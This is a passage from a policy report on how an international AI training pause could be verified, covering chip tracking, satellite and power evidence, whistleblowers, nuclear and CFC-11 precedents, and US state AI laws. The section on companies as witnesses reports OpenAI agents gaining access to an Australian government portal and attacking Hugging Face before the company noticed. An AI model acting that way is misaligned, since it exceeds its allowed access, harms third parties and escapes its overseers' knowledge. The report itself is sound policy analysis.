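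Inspectors at a chip factory would depend less on paperwork, because they could estimate its maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Output below the maximum doesn't necessarily mean that chips are missing, because factories have idle periods and scrap faulty chips. Factory inspections also reveal nothing about chips made earlier, or about where new ones go after they leave.

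False records can help a verifier because they may contradict other documents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives an example from Syria. Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. The contradiction supported the IAEA's case, but Israel had found the building years earlier.

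*How to Catch a GPU* points out that if a verifier can follow every new chip, it needs to search for hidden capacity only once, when a country joins the agreement. This is perhaps the best argument for tracking chips. A search for buildings would have to continue for as long as the pause lasted, because a government could build a new one at any time.

### What satellites and power readings can show

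A large AI data centre is easy to spot from above because its chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outside the building. Satellite images show the number of cooling units and sometimes the fans on each one, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes. Epoch AI also looks for rows of backup generators and a substation, according to its *Methodology*. In China a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, so a search method developed on American sites may work less well there.

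Satellite images can also contradict an owner's claims about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Company announcements about both differed from the construction visible in the images, though the analysts already knew where to look.

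Ordinary data centres have generators, substations and cooling units too. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, counting only buildings already labelled as data centres. An image of the roof cannot show which chips are underneath or what they are doing.

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a verifier can also look for unexplained power use or for warm buildings in infrared images. Wasil and colleagues think power readings could give a rough estimate of how much computing a site does, though perhaps one accurate enough to catch only large violations. But a factory, a cold store or a cryptocurrency mine can use as much power as an AI cluster.

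All these signs get weaker as the site gets smaller. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. The table scales this figure to sites of other sizes and shows how long each would need to reach the MIRI draft's limit, on the slower assumptions.

| Chips at one site | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Could a verifier find it? (Scher and colleagues) |
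|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 megawatts | 7 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 12 megawatts | 3 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | 29 days | Unsure |
| 100 | 0.12 megawatts | 9.5 months | Quite difficult below this size |

The 1,000-chip row is the most worrying, because a site of that size might escape a search yet could break the limit in a month. Public trackers mostly study much larger sites. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 96 of them, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The average is about 157 megawatts per site, roughly 130 times what 1,000 H100s need.

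### How distributed training weakens a site search

Distributed training spreads one training run across several data centres, which exchange their results over long-distance links. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run that needs 100,000 H100s uses 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. They think a government determined to cheat could easily afford this, even if it raised the cost by 30%. A verifier looking for a single 120-megawatt site would find nothing, and each 6-megawatt site would resemble many ordinary data centres.

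When they wrote in 2024, most demonstrations of the more loosely connected methods had been small, although Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centres. They expected the methods to work at large scale but were unsure how well. This uncertainty matters less under the MIRI draft's low limit, because a single site with 5,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Distributed training matters more for a covert project that aims far above the limit.

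Spreading a project across many sites makes much less difference to a verifier that tracks chips. If 100,000 chips are unaccounted for, the gap in the records is the same whether they sit in one building or 20. Running more sites also requires more builders, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

### People who know

Frontier AI projects have so far needed hundreds of skilled people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3, and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the staff who maintain the data centres.

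Some people working on a secret project might report it if they expected protection. Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers asylum, although they note that governments may need a further agreement to make reporting an AI violation a recognised ground for it. Financial rewards could also encourage reports. According to Wasil and colleagues, three people who reported the misuse of customers' funds at the American bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million between them. But those informants could rely on a functioning legal system. A researcher in a secret state laboratory might have no safe way to contact an inspector, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person. Baker and colleagues point out that such meetings require the cooperation of the party under inspection.

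At such meetings, inspectors can question people who would never volunteer information. They can compare several researchers' accounts of the same project to look for contradictions. An evasive answer may be innocent, since the researcher may be protecting a lawful secret or may have forgotten. Consistent answers do not prove much either if each person knows only one compartment of the programme. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors to solve this problem, because governments could easily abuse them.

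Interviews could be especially useful for checking the ban on research, since research may need few chips and so leave little trace in satellite images or supply records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, with a separate group for covert projects. If AI systems take over more of the research, however, a covert project will need fewer people, and interviews will provide weaker evidence.

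National intelligence agencies can look for secret projects using spies, intercepted messages and hacking, without the host country's permission. The MIRI draft lets the United States and China each run their own verification effort alongside the Technical Body's. Baker finds that nuclear inspectors at the IAEA learn about suspected secret sites mainly through tips from national agencies, and that the IAEA has no comparably thorough process of its own for finding them.

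Intelligence can also be badly wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials claimed that Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, but the tubes were for artillery rockets. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and later admitted that he had lied. A large order of AI chips for a lawful classified programme could similarly be mistaken for a violation of the pause. Intelligence agencies also keep their sources secret, so a government accused of cheating can dismiss the evidence as invented.

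### Turning a tip into a finding

A challenge inspection can establish whether a tip about a secret project is true. Inspections are too expensive and intrusive for searching a whole country, so the verifier needs cheaper methods to choose where to inspect. Baker compares this to giving people a cheap screening test, then a precise test to those it flags.

In Iran, the IAEA asked to visit three suspected sites, at least some of which it had learned about from other governments. Inspectors took swabs and found man-made uranium particles at all three, which Iran struggled to explain. In North Korea, intelligence about undeclared plutonium production led the IAEA to demand a special inspection in 1993. North Korea refused, and the following month it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. Other governments learned a good deal from the refusal, even though the inspectors never got in.

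Under the MIRI draft, a government breaks the rules by keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together in an undeclared place, so inspectors who found 1,000 undeclared chips would not have to prove what the chips had computed. An empty hall would be much harder to interpret, because it might be an ordinary data centre waiting for equipment, and even a thorough inspection could not establish that no chips had been there the week before.

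### Three programmes that governments hid for years

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material. After Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors visited only the buildings where Iraq had declared material, so they missed some of the work going on next door. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of the programme too. Iraq relied heavily on calutrons, large magnetic separators from the 1940s that Western experts considered obsolete and were not looking for.

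Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme came to light about a decade after it began, because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The ceasefire terms let inspectors go almost anywhere, and an Iraqi defector told American officials about the programme's calutrons. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

Afterwards, according to Baker, the IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples and demanding design information about new facilities earlier. It also negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and which over half of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states have adopted. The original negotiators had left the gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities. They had also thought that few states could produce nuclear material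 without outside help, and that governments would never accept inspectors searching widely. A pause agreement would repeat the first mistake if it relied entirely on intelligence agencies to find hidden chips.

The Soviet Union hid a much larger programme. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly developed biological weapons and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible.

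Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute at Biopreparat, part of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for more than 14 years. Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet leadership. Officials from both countries visited four sites in 1991, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia agreed to further visits that year, but these soon ended. Negotiations on an inspection system for the convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, leaving the convention without a means of detecting another secret programme.

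The Biopreparat case suggests that large secret projects don't necessarily leak. Biopreparat employed far more people than any AI developer lists as contributors, yet it took a senior defector, Pasechnik, to expose it. He could defect only because he was on a trip to France, and a government that had learned from his case might not let someone in his position travel.

Western intelligence agencies did better with Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom, which they watched for several years. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a new plant, and four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced what they knew. Satellite images showed construction work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, so public disclosure came about three years after the main construction began, but before any centrifuges were running.

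The IAEA inspected Fordow the following month and then began regular visits. The UN Security Council tightened sanctions in 2010, and under a 2015 agreement Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow, though it resumed in 2019. Iran had argued that it need not declare a plant until six months before nuclear material arrived, while the IAEA wanted to know as soon as Iran decided to build. A pause would raise the same question of when a site must be declared. If a government had to declare a data centre only when the chips arrived, leaving a half-built one undeclared would not be a violation, and the verifier would lose the period when it had the most time to react.

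None of the three discoveries began with a routine inspection, and even the quickest took years. In three years, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete nearly 40 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit. Late discovery would still have some value, because one run of that size would not be enough to build superintelligence, and a project trying to do so would probably have to continue for much longer. But a verifier that took as long as these governments did would be relying on the project to fail or progress slowly.

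### How reassuring is the nuclear record?

Baker's main finding sounds much more hopeful. He examined three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that the strongest verification system for each has had no known major failure. These systems are the IAEA's inspections under the Additional Protocol, the inspections under the main American-Russian missile treaties, and a global network of about 300 stations that detects nuclear tests.

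Baker's data would not include a government that cheated without being discovered. He acknowledges this but thinks there have probably been few such cases. A government that builds a bomb usually wants others to know, for deterrence or prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal their predecessors' secrets. These reasons apply less to AI. A government with a forbidden model might gain more by using it quietly for hacking or further research, and if the model were as dangerous as MIRI fears, the next government might reveal it too late.

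The strongest systems have also faced very few known attempts to cheat. Baker himself calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. Even a system that catches only half of all cheats would catch three out of three one time in eight.

The weaker system before the Additional Protocol has a longer and more mixed record. It apparently deterred governments from diverting large amounts of material from declared sites, since Baker found no attempt to do so in about 50 years. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities instead, and the inspections did not reveal them. Baker and colleagues' argument about the weakest part would predict this. Even under the stronger system, the IAEA often takes a long time to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both types of agreement in force had undeclared nuclear activity.

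Nuclear inspectors can look for radiation and shock waves, which chips and training runs do not produce. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and a swab can pick up particles after the equipment has gone, as it did in Iran. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and the monitoring network detected all six North Korean tests. Baker suggests that engineers could build some traceability into chips, for example with a log that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. His optimism about verifying AI depends on governments and companies doing that work first, and it concerns projects that use thousands of specialised chips.

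### Is political will the main obstacle?

Scher and Thiergart think that verification is likely to be feasible for many AI agreements, even at short notice, but that it would take substantial political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. Most of the technology is not ready, but they argue that access can often replace it, since inspectors can visit data centres, count chips and install cameras without new technology. MIRI expects governments to accept very intrusive inspections, and to spend billions on them, if they come to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. The history of nuclear inspections offers some support for this. Governments had regarded far-reaching searches as politically unacceptable, but many agreed to them after they saw what Iraq had hidden.

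*How to Catch a GPU* gives the main reason to doubt that inspectors would find a secret project. Finding a forbidden facility "becomes intractable" as its size falls, because small facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. More inspectors would help, but they would have to enter universities, offices and, if people could pool gaming hardware for a large training run, eventually homes. Inspections also require the host government to have the political will to comply, which a signatory with a covert project lacks.

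Detection gets harder over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before. If that continued for three years, a cluster could match the computing capacity of today's 6-megawatt site with only about 1.5 megawatts. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could prevent training runs of a given size indefinitely. They would use verification mainly to give society time to prepare defences, and they mention limits on chip manufacturing as a costly way to gain more time. The MIRI draft restricts improvements to chips and algorithms, but it may need to work for decades.

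MIRI is probably right that existing methods could find most sites with 10,000 chips or more if governments allowed their use. Sites with 1,000 chips or fewer would be hard to spot even with political will, so finding them depends on chip records and informants. Yet 1,000 chips are enough to break the draft's limit within a month. In the invented country, 1,000 chips are 0.05% of the national stock, so the records would have to be extremely accurate to rule out any forbidden run. They could be less accurate and still rule out a covert project large enough to build superintelligence, but nobody knows how much less.

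## What can local governments, companies and individuals see?

A data centre with 1,000 chips is hard to spot from space, but many people know something about it. An official approved the building, an electricity company connected it, and technicians work inside. These are all sub-state actors, meaning any organisation or person below national government, from a province to a single employee. Each knows one part of the data centre well but very little about the rest. The table uses American examples.

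| Who | What they can observe | What they usually can't tell | Who can make them disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning office | The size of the building, and often its generators and cooling equipment | Which chips are inside | Anyone, under public records laws, unless an exception applies |
| Electricity company | How much power a site requests and uses | What the power is for | State utility regulators and courts |
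| Cloud company | Who rents its chips, how many and for how long | What the customer is computing | Courts and federal investigators |
| State AI regulator | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Anything the developer has redacted or failed to notice | State legislators, within limits |
| Outside researcher | Construction and equipment visible in images | Whether the chips are running | Researchers usually publish without compulsion |
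| Employee | The project, or one compartment of it | What other teams are doing | Courts, except where secrecy law prevents it |

Among businesses, cloud companies are probably the best placed to see large AI workloads. On the slower assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, so a company that rented out the chips would have a large invoice for it. The invoice would not show whether the customer was training a model or running one, and each company knows only about its own customers.

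None of these actors has a duty to tell an international verifier anything. American states could not easily volunteer information either, because the US Constitution bars them from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for agreements with foreign powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention gets around this by requiring members to apply its bans to everyone on their territory and set up a national authority to deal with the inspectors. In the United States, chemical plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals report to the Commerce Department, and the federal government passes the declarations on. A pause agreement could use the same route for building permits, electricity records and cloud invoices. This works well against a cheating company but much less well against a cheating national government, which would have to forward the evidence against itself.

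### What Texas learned about its data centres

Texas recently showed how much a state can find out about data centres when it controls their connection to the grid. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centre projects waiting to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. The same day, ERCOT paused its first group study of large power users and stopped approving power for new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The audit covered each project's power, water, public subsidies, effects on neighbours and ownership, according to Seyfarth's *Texas Pauses Pending Data Center Grid Interconnections for Project-by-Project Audit* (2026).

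About 95% of the projects answered a survey of more than 250 questions, but individual answers stayed confidential. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their locations and their energy, water and noise figures. Only six projects had said they were willing by December 3, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Because some developers worried about revealing their locations, ERCOT offered to publish the county instead of exact coordinates. It will not name the projects that refuse.

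The state therefore has answers from 95% of the projects, while the public may get answers from fewer than 2%. An international verifier without special access would see only what the public sees. The audit concerned local effects, so even the confidential answers may reveal little about chips or training. But a regulator that can get 250 answers by withholding a grid connection could presumably get a chip count the same way.

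The grid pause did not automatically affect existing facilities or projects outside ERCOT's area, as Bavto (2026) points out in *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*. It also did not apply to sites that generate all their own power, because they need no grid connection. The 75-megawatt threshold was also high for an AI pause. At about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, a site just below it could run more than 60,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 11 hours.

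Some officials can still detect a data centre that generates its own power on site, because gas turbines normally need an air pollution permit. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres as well. That second pause had ended by November 16, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* relays a report that SpaceX received an air permit for a $24 billion project. National Law Review found no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's audit reports are due on December 10, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January.

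Requests to a utility can also lead a verifier to overestimate what exists. In August, ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 projects with a potential demand of over 474 gigawatts, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. The chair of the state's utility commission said that much of it would never arrive, so an estimate of the number of chips in Texas based on this queue would be far too high.

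### What Illinois and New York will require

Two new state laws require AI developers to disclose information about their models. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its registration portal opened on November 10, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

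Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That threshold of 10^26 operations is 100 times the limit in the MIRI draft, so a company could train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, 50 times the draft's limit, without having to report to either state. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

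Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors learn more than state officials, who learn more than legislators. The engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, gives the auditor unredacted access to all reasonably necessary material, although the developer may forbid copying and note-taking. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it chooses. From 2029, legislators get an annual report that anonymizes incidents and groups them together. The bill lets officials send incident reports to the federal government but doesn't mention foreign or international bodies.

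The audit checks whether the company met the Act's transparency rules and followed its own safety plan, which is different from checking compliance with a pause. The law sets no upper limit on training, so a developer could train a model of 10^27 FLOP and still pass the audit.

Even so, the laws create records that do not exist elsewhere. Both states will receive summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks that large developers see in their internal use of models. These summaries matter because developers often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them to customers. In New York, the public may also report suspected incidents, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

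New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, so one state could be investigating an incident before the other has heard of it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential reports between states over a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states with no AI law of their own, but the reports would stay in the United States.

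A covert project would probably fall outside these laws anyway. The laws apply to developers in other places mainly because people in Illinois or New York can use their models. A project in another state that released nothing and had no customers might have no connection to Illinois or New York.

### Federal land, federal work and pre-emption

Local officials have much less authority on a military base than outside it. American states and cities generally cannot apply zoning rules to the federal government, and they may have little power over private companies on some federal land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres and power plants. Local planning offices might not have the files on data centres at such sites that they would have on data centres elsewhere.

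States keep some power over federal facilities. The Clean Air Act makes these facilities follow state air pollution rules, so a state regulator may know how many generators a base has. But the President can exempt a federal source of pollution for a year at a time if he finds this is in the "paramount interest" of the country. This exemption depends on the President's own judgement, as does the American right to refuse a chemical inspection.

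State AI laws are even less useful for seeing government work. The Illinois bill defines a developer as a private person or organisation, so it would not cover a federal agency training its own model. It also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A contractor training a secret model for the Pentagon might still count as a developer, but it could leave out risks from the government's lawful use of the model.

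Illinois's enacted law also limits cities by reserving AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Chicago cannot pass its own law requiring AI developers to report on training, though it can still ask them about their buildings, including details such as height.

Congress could do the same to the states through pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. The proposed Great American AI Act would do this on a large scale. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but thinks the extent of its pre-emption makes the bill harmful on balance as written. President Trump also signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

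Federal pre-emption of state laws would not necessarily reduce what a verifier can learn. One federal rule with a lower threshold would cover every state and give international inspectors a single office to deal with. The risk is that Congress removes the state duties without replacing them. Illinois could also stop receiving incident reports while its own law remained in force, because its bill lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard, which need not require them to send reports to the state.

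Confidentiality agreements can stop officials from sharing information they already have. A city may promise not to reveal a developer's identity or power needs in return for a chance to attract the project. Some Texas legislators want to make all agreements between data centres and municipalities public. During a pause, such agreements should at least not prevent a city from informing the national authority, since the developer's commercial reasons for secrecy do not apply to that authority in the same way.

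### Two satellite case studies

Researchers using satellite images don't need cooperation from a site's owner. In its study of Ajman and Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists compared ordinary daylight images with public statements and permits. The study focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

In Ajman, the images covered May 2024 to November 2025. The developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free image from the previous day supported this. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date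 for the first phase.

At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the analyst identified three electrical substations. The local utility had already published the capacity of two of them, one of which was 150 megawatts. The third was about the same size as that one, so the analyst estimated that it could also supply 150 megawatts, which roughly matched what the utility later announced. Estimates from cooling equipment were much less precise, putting the site's power at 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. The difference between the low and high estimates is enough to power about 250,000 H100s, more than the invented country's entire exempt stock.

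The Memphis case also showed that local people can use a photograph to check a site against its permit. According to the Federation, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but a flight over the site revealed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained, and the company began removing the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines by July, and a satellite image from October showed 12. A count was enough to reveal the excess because the permit stated a number, but it could not cover turbines elsewhere. xAI has also used turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre in the Memphis area.

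The images did not show what chips were inside, what they were computing, or even how fast the cooling fans were turning. The Federation doubts that analysts could reliably find large data centres from scratch, because many look like other industrial buildings. The study also cannot give a probability of detection, because it examined two well-documented sites and did not test whether analysts could find sites they did not already know about. It did not test thermal images, though a satellite launched in March 2026 can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

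### How air samples exposed banned CFC-11

Environmental scientists once detected a large hidden violation of the Montreal Protocol without knowing where to look. The treaty banned production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. The ban applied worldwide from 2010, with minor exceptions, and governments reported that production had practically stopped.

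After 2012, the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell only about half as fast as before. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, to about a quarter above the 2002 to 2012 average. Some uncertainty remained because old foam and refrigerators still leak the gas lawfully and changes in the wind affect the measurements.

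In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 extra tonnes of the gas a year, plus or minus 3,000, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest, partly because few stations monitor other industrial regions.

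China's national government had promised to end production, but a small foam factory could save money by buying the banned chemical. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using it. One manufacturer said local officials phoned him before city inspections so he could shut his factory. The Montreal Protocol relies on figures from national governments and has no inspectors of its own. Officials in Beijing could therefore have reported zero production in good faith while factories and some local officials made the figure false.

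China began a national crackdown after the discovery. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that the region's yearly emissions had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes, plus or minus 3,000, and by 2019 were no higher than in 2008 to 2012. The response was quick, but discovery had taken more than five years. Park and colleagues estimated that up to 112,000 extra tonnes of the gas might remain in foam and other products, from which it will slowly escape.

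China had similar trouble enforcing its 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining. Its recorded share of worldwide Bitcoin mining fell to zero that summer, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that it had risen to about 21% by January 2022. The estimate relies on miners' apparent internet locations, which can be wrong, but it suggests that a lot of mining continued despite the ban. A province that wanted jobs or tax revenue from a data centre might likewise be slow to enforce a pause.

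No measurement from abroad gives a country's total training FLOP in the way that air samples give total emissions of the gas CFC-11. Scientists could treat an unexplained increase in CFC-11 as evidence of a violation because the gas has no significant natural source and almost nobody could lawfully make more. The only traces of a training run are heat and electricity use, which lawful computing produces too. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses roughly 830 megawatt-hours, less than 100 American homes use in a year, and no neighbouring country could pick that out of another's electricity use.

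### Companies as witnesses

AI developers have the most detailed records of their own training runs, but they may falsify them to protect themselves. A rival, supplier or customer may notice if they do. Even an honest company's account can be unreliable, because the company may not know what its systems have done.

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal, but the company did not learn of this until August. If an inspector had asked about the incident in July, OpenAI could have given a false answer in good faith. A month after the June incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

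Reporting deadlines do not solve this. The 72 hours in New York's rule start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has, so a company that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time. The duty to report might not apply at all, because the Illinois bill, which closely follows the same template, limits "critical safety incident" to narrow cases such as injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

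A verifier should ask companies for records made automatically at the time, such as logs and invoices, as well as their own descriptions of their activity. It should also collect reports from the other party to a transaction. A cloud company's bill and a customer's declaration come from parties with different interests, though both documents may contain the same error if they rely on the same software.

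### Whistleblowers, and secrets they may not reveal

An employee can explain the purpose of a project, which meters and invoices can't show. The protection available to employees depends on their job, what they report and to whom.

The Illinois bill bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to state officials, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a technician who noticed an undeclared row of chips would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The bill doesn't protect reports to a foreign inspector, and a breach of an international pause would not violate the Act unless legislators added the pause to it.

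Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and tell senior officers about reports every quarter. The channel is useful when managers don't know about a violation. If they ordered it, they learn from the report that somebody has noticed, and in a small secret team they might guess who.

The law prohibits most disclosures about classified work. An American who gave an international inspector classified information about a programme without permission could go to prison, even if the programme broke a treaty. Intelligence staff may instead take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, but this process keeps the information within the government. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the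 intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld from the committees a complaint that the inspector general had found credible and urgent.

Going outside such channels is risky. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, revealed in 1992 that his country had secretly developed new nerve agents while negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The authorities jailed him and tried him for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994. Few researchers would accept that danger, and those with families in the country might have even more to lose.

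A pause agreement could require each party to make one exception to its secrecy laws. A cleared employee could then tell a designated international official that a prohibited run had taken place, and where, but not what the model was for. That information would be enough to request an inspection. Governments would worry that a disgruntled employee or a foreign spy could use the channel to expose a secret site. They would probably insist on having their own official present, and many employees would then stay silent.

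### Could a criminal group run a project?

Critics of a pause sometimes ask what would stop a drug cartel from developing AI. Such groups have money, experience of smuggling and no interest in obeying a treaty. If lawful AI research stopped, some researchers might work for anyone who paid them. Several criminal organisations could probably afford 1,000 H100s, which cost about $31 million at the 2025 price and would be enough to break the MIRI draft's limit.

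However, one run at that limit would not produce superintelligence, and a cartel would have to keep a team of scarce specialists together for a much longer project. Most chips would still be used legally to run existing models, so the pause need not flood the black market with unwanted hardware. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is a precedent for dealing with the problem through national law. It requires every state to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

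Local observers are more useful against criminals than against governments. A cartel can bribe or threaten people, but it cannot classify its data centre, claim a national security exemption or order the electricity company to keep quiet. The national government normally wants to catch the cartel, so a utility or neighbour can report it to authorities who have a reason to act. This advantage disappears in territory the government does not control, and it shrinks where officials profit from the project.

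Authorities also have to act on a tip in time. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo built a factory to make the nerve agent sarin. Neighbours complained of strange smells in July 1994, and by November police scientists had found traces of sarin's breakdown products in soil near the cult's compound. A national newspaper reported the finding on January 1, 1995. The police planned a raid for March 22, but the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway on March 20, killing 13 people.

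## How many chips could be missing from the count?

A verifier does not need a tip to suspect that chips are missing. It can use factory, customs and company records to work out how many chips a country ought to have, and then subtract the ones it has found:

unaccounted chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − chips located

The opening stock is the number of chips the country had when the count began. Retirements are chips that have broken or that their owners have scrapped. A calculation like this one, done a year into the pause, could have produced the invented country's figure of 100,000 missing chips.

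| Item | H100-equivalents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,200,000 | 95,000 |
| Plus production | 300,000 | 15,000 |
| Plus imports | 650,000 | 20,000 |
| Minus exports | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Minus retirements | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected stock | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Minus chips located | 1,900,000 | Treated as exact |
| Unaccounted for | 100,000 | 100,000 |

A standard error is the typical size of the mistake in an estimate. If the mistakes are independent, the standard error of the total is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. Here that is about 100,000 chips, or 5% of the expected stock.

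### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation for uranium and plutonium. Paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, requires the IAEA to state in its technical conclusions how much material is unaccounted for in each area over a given period, and how accurate that figure is.

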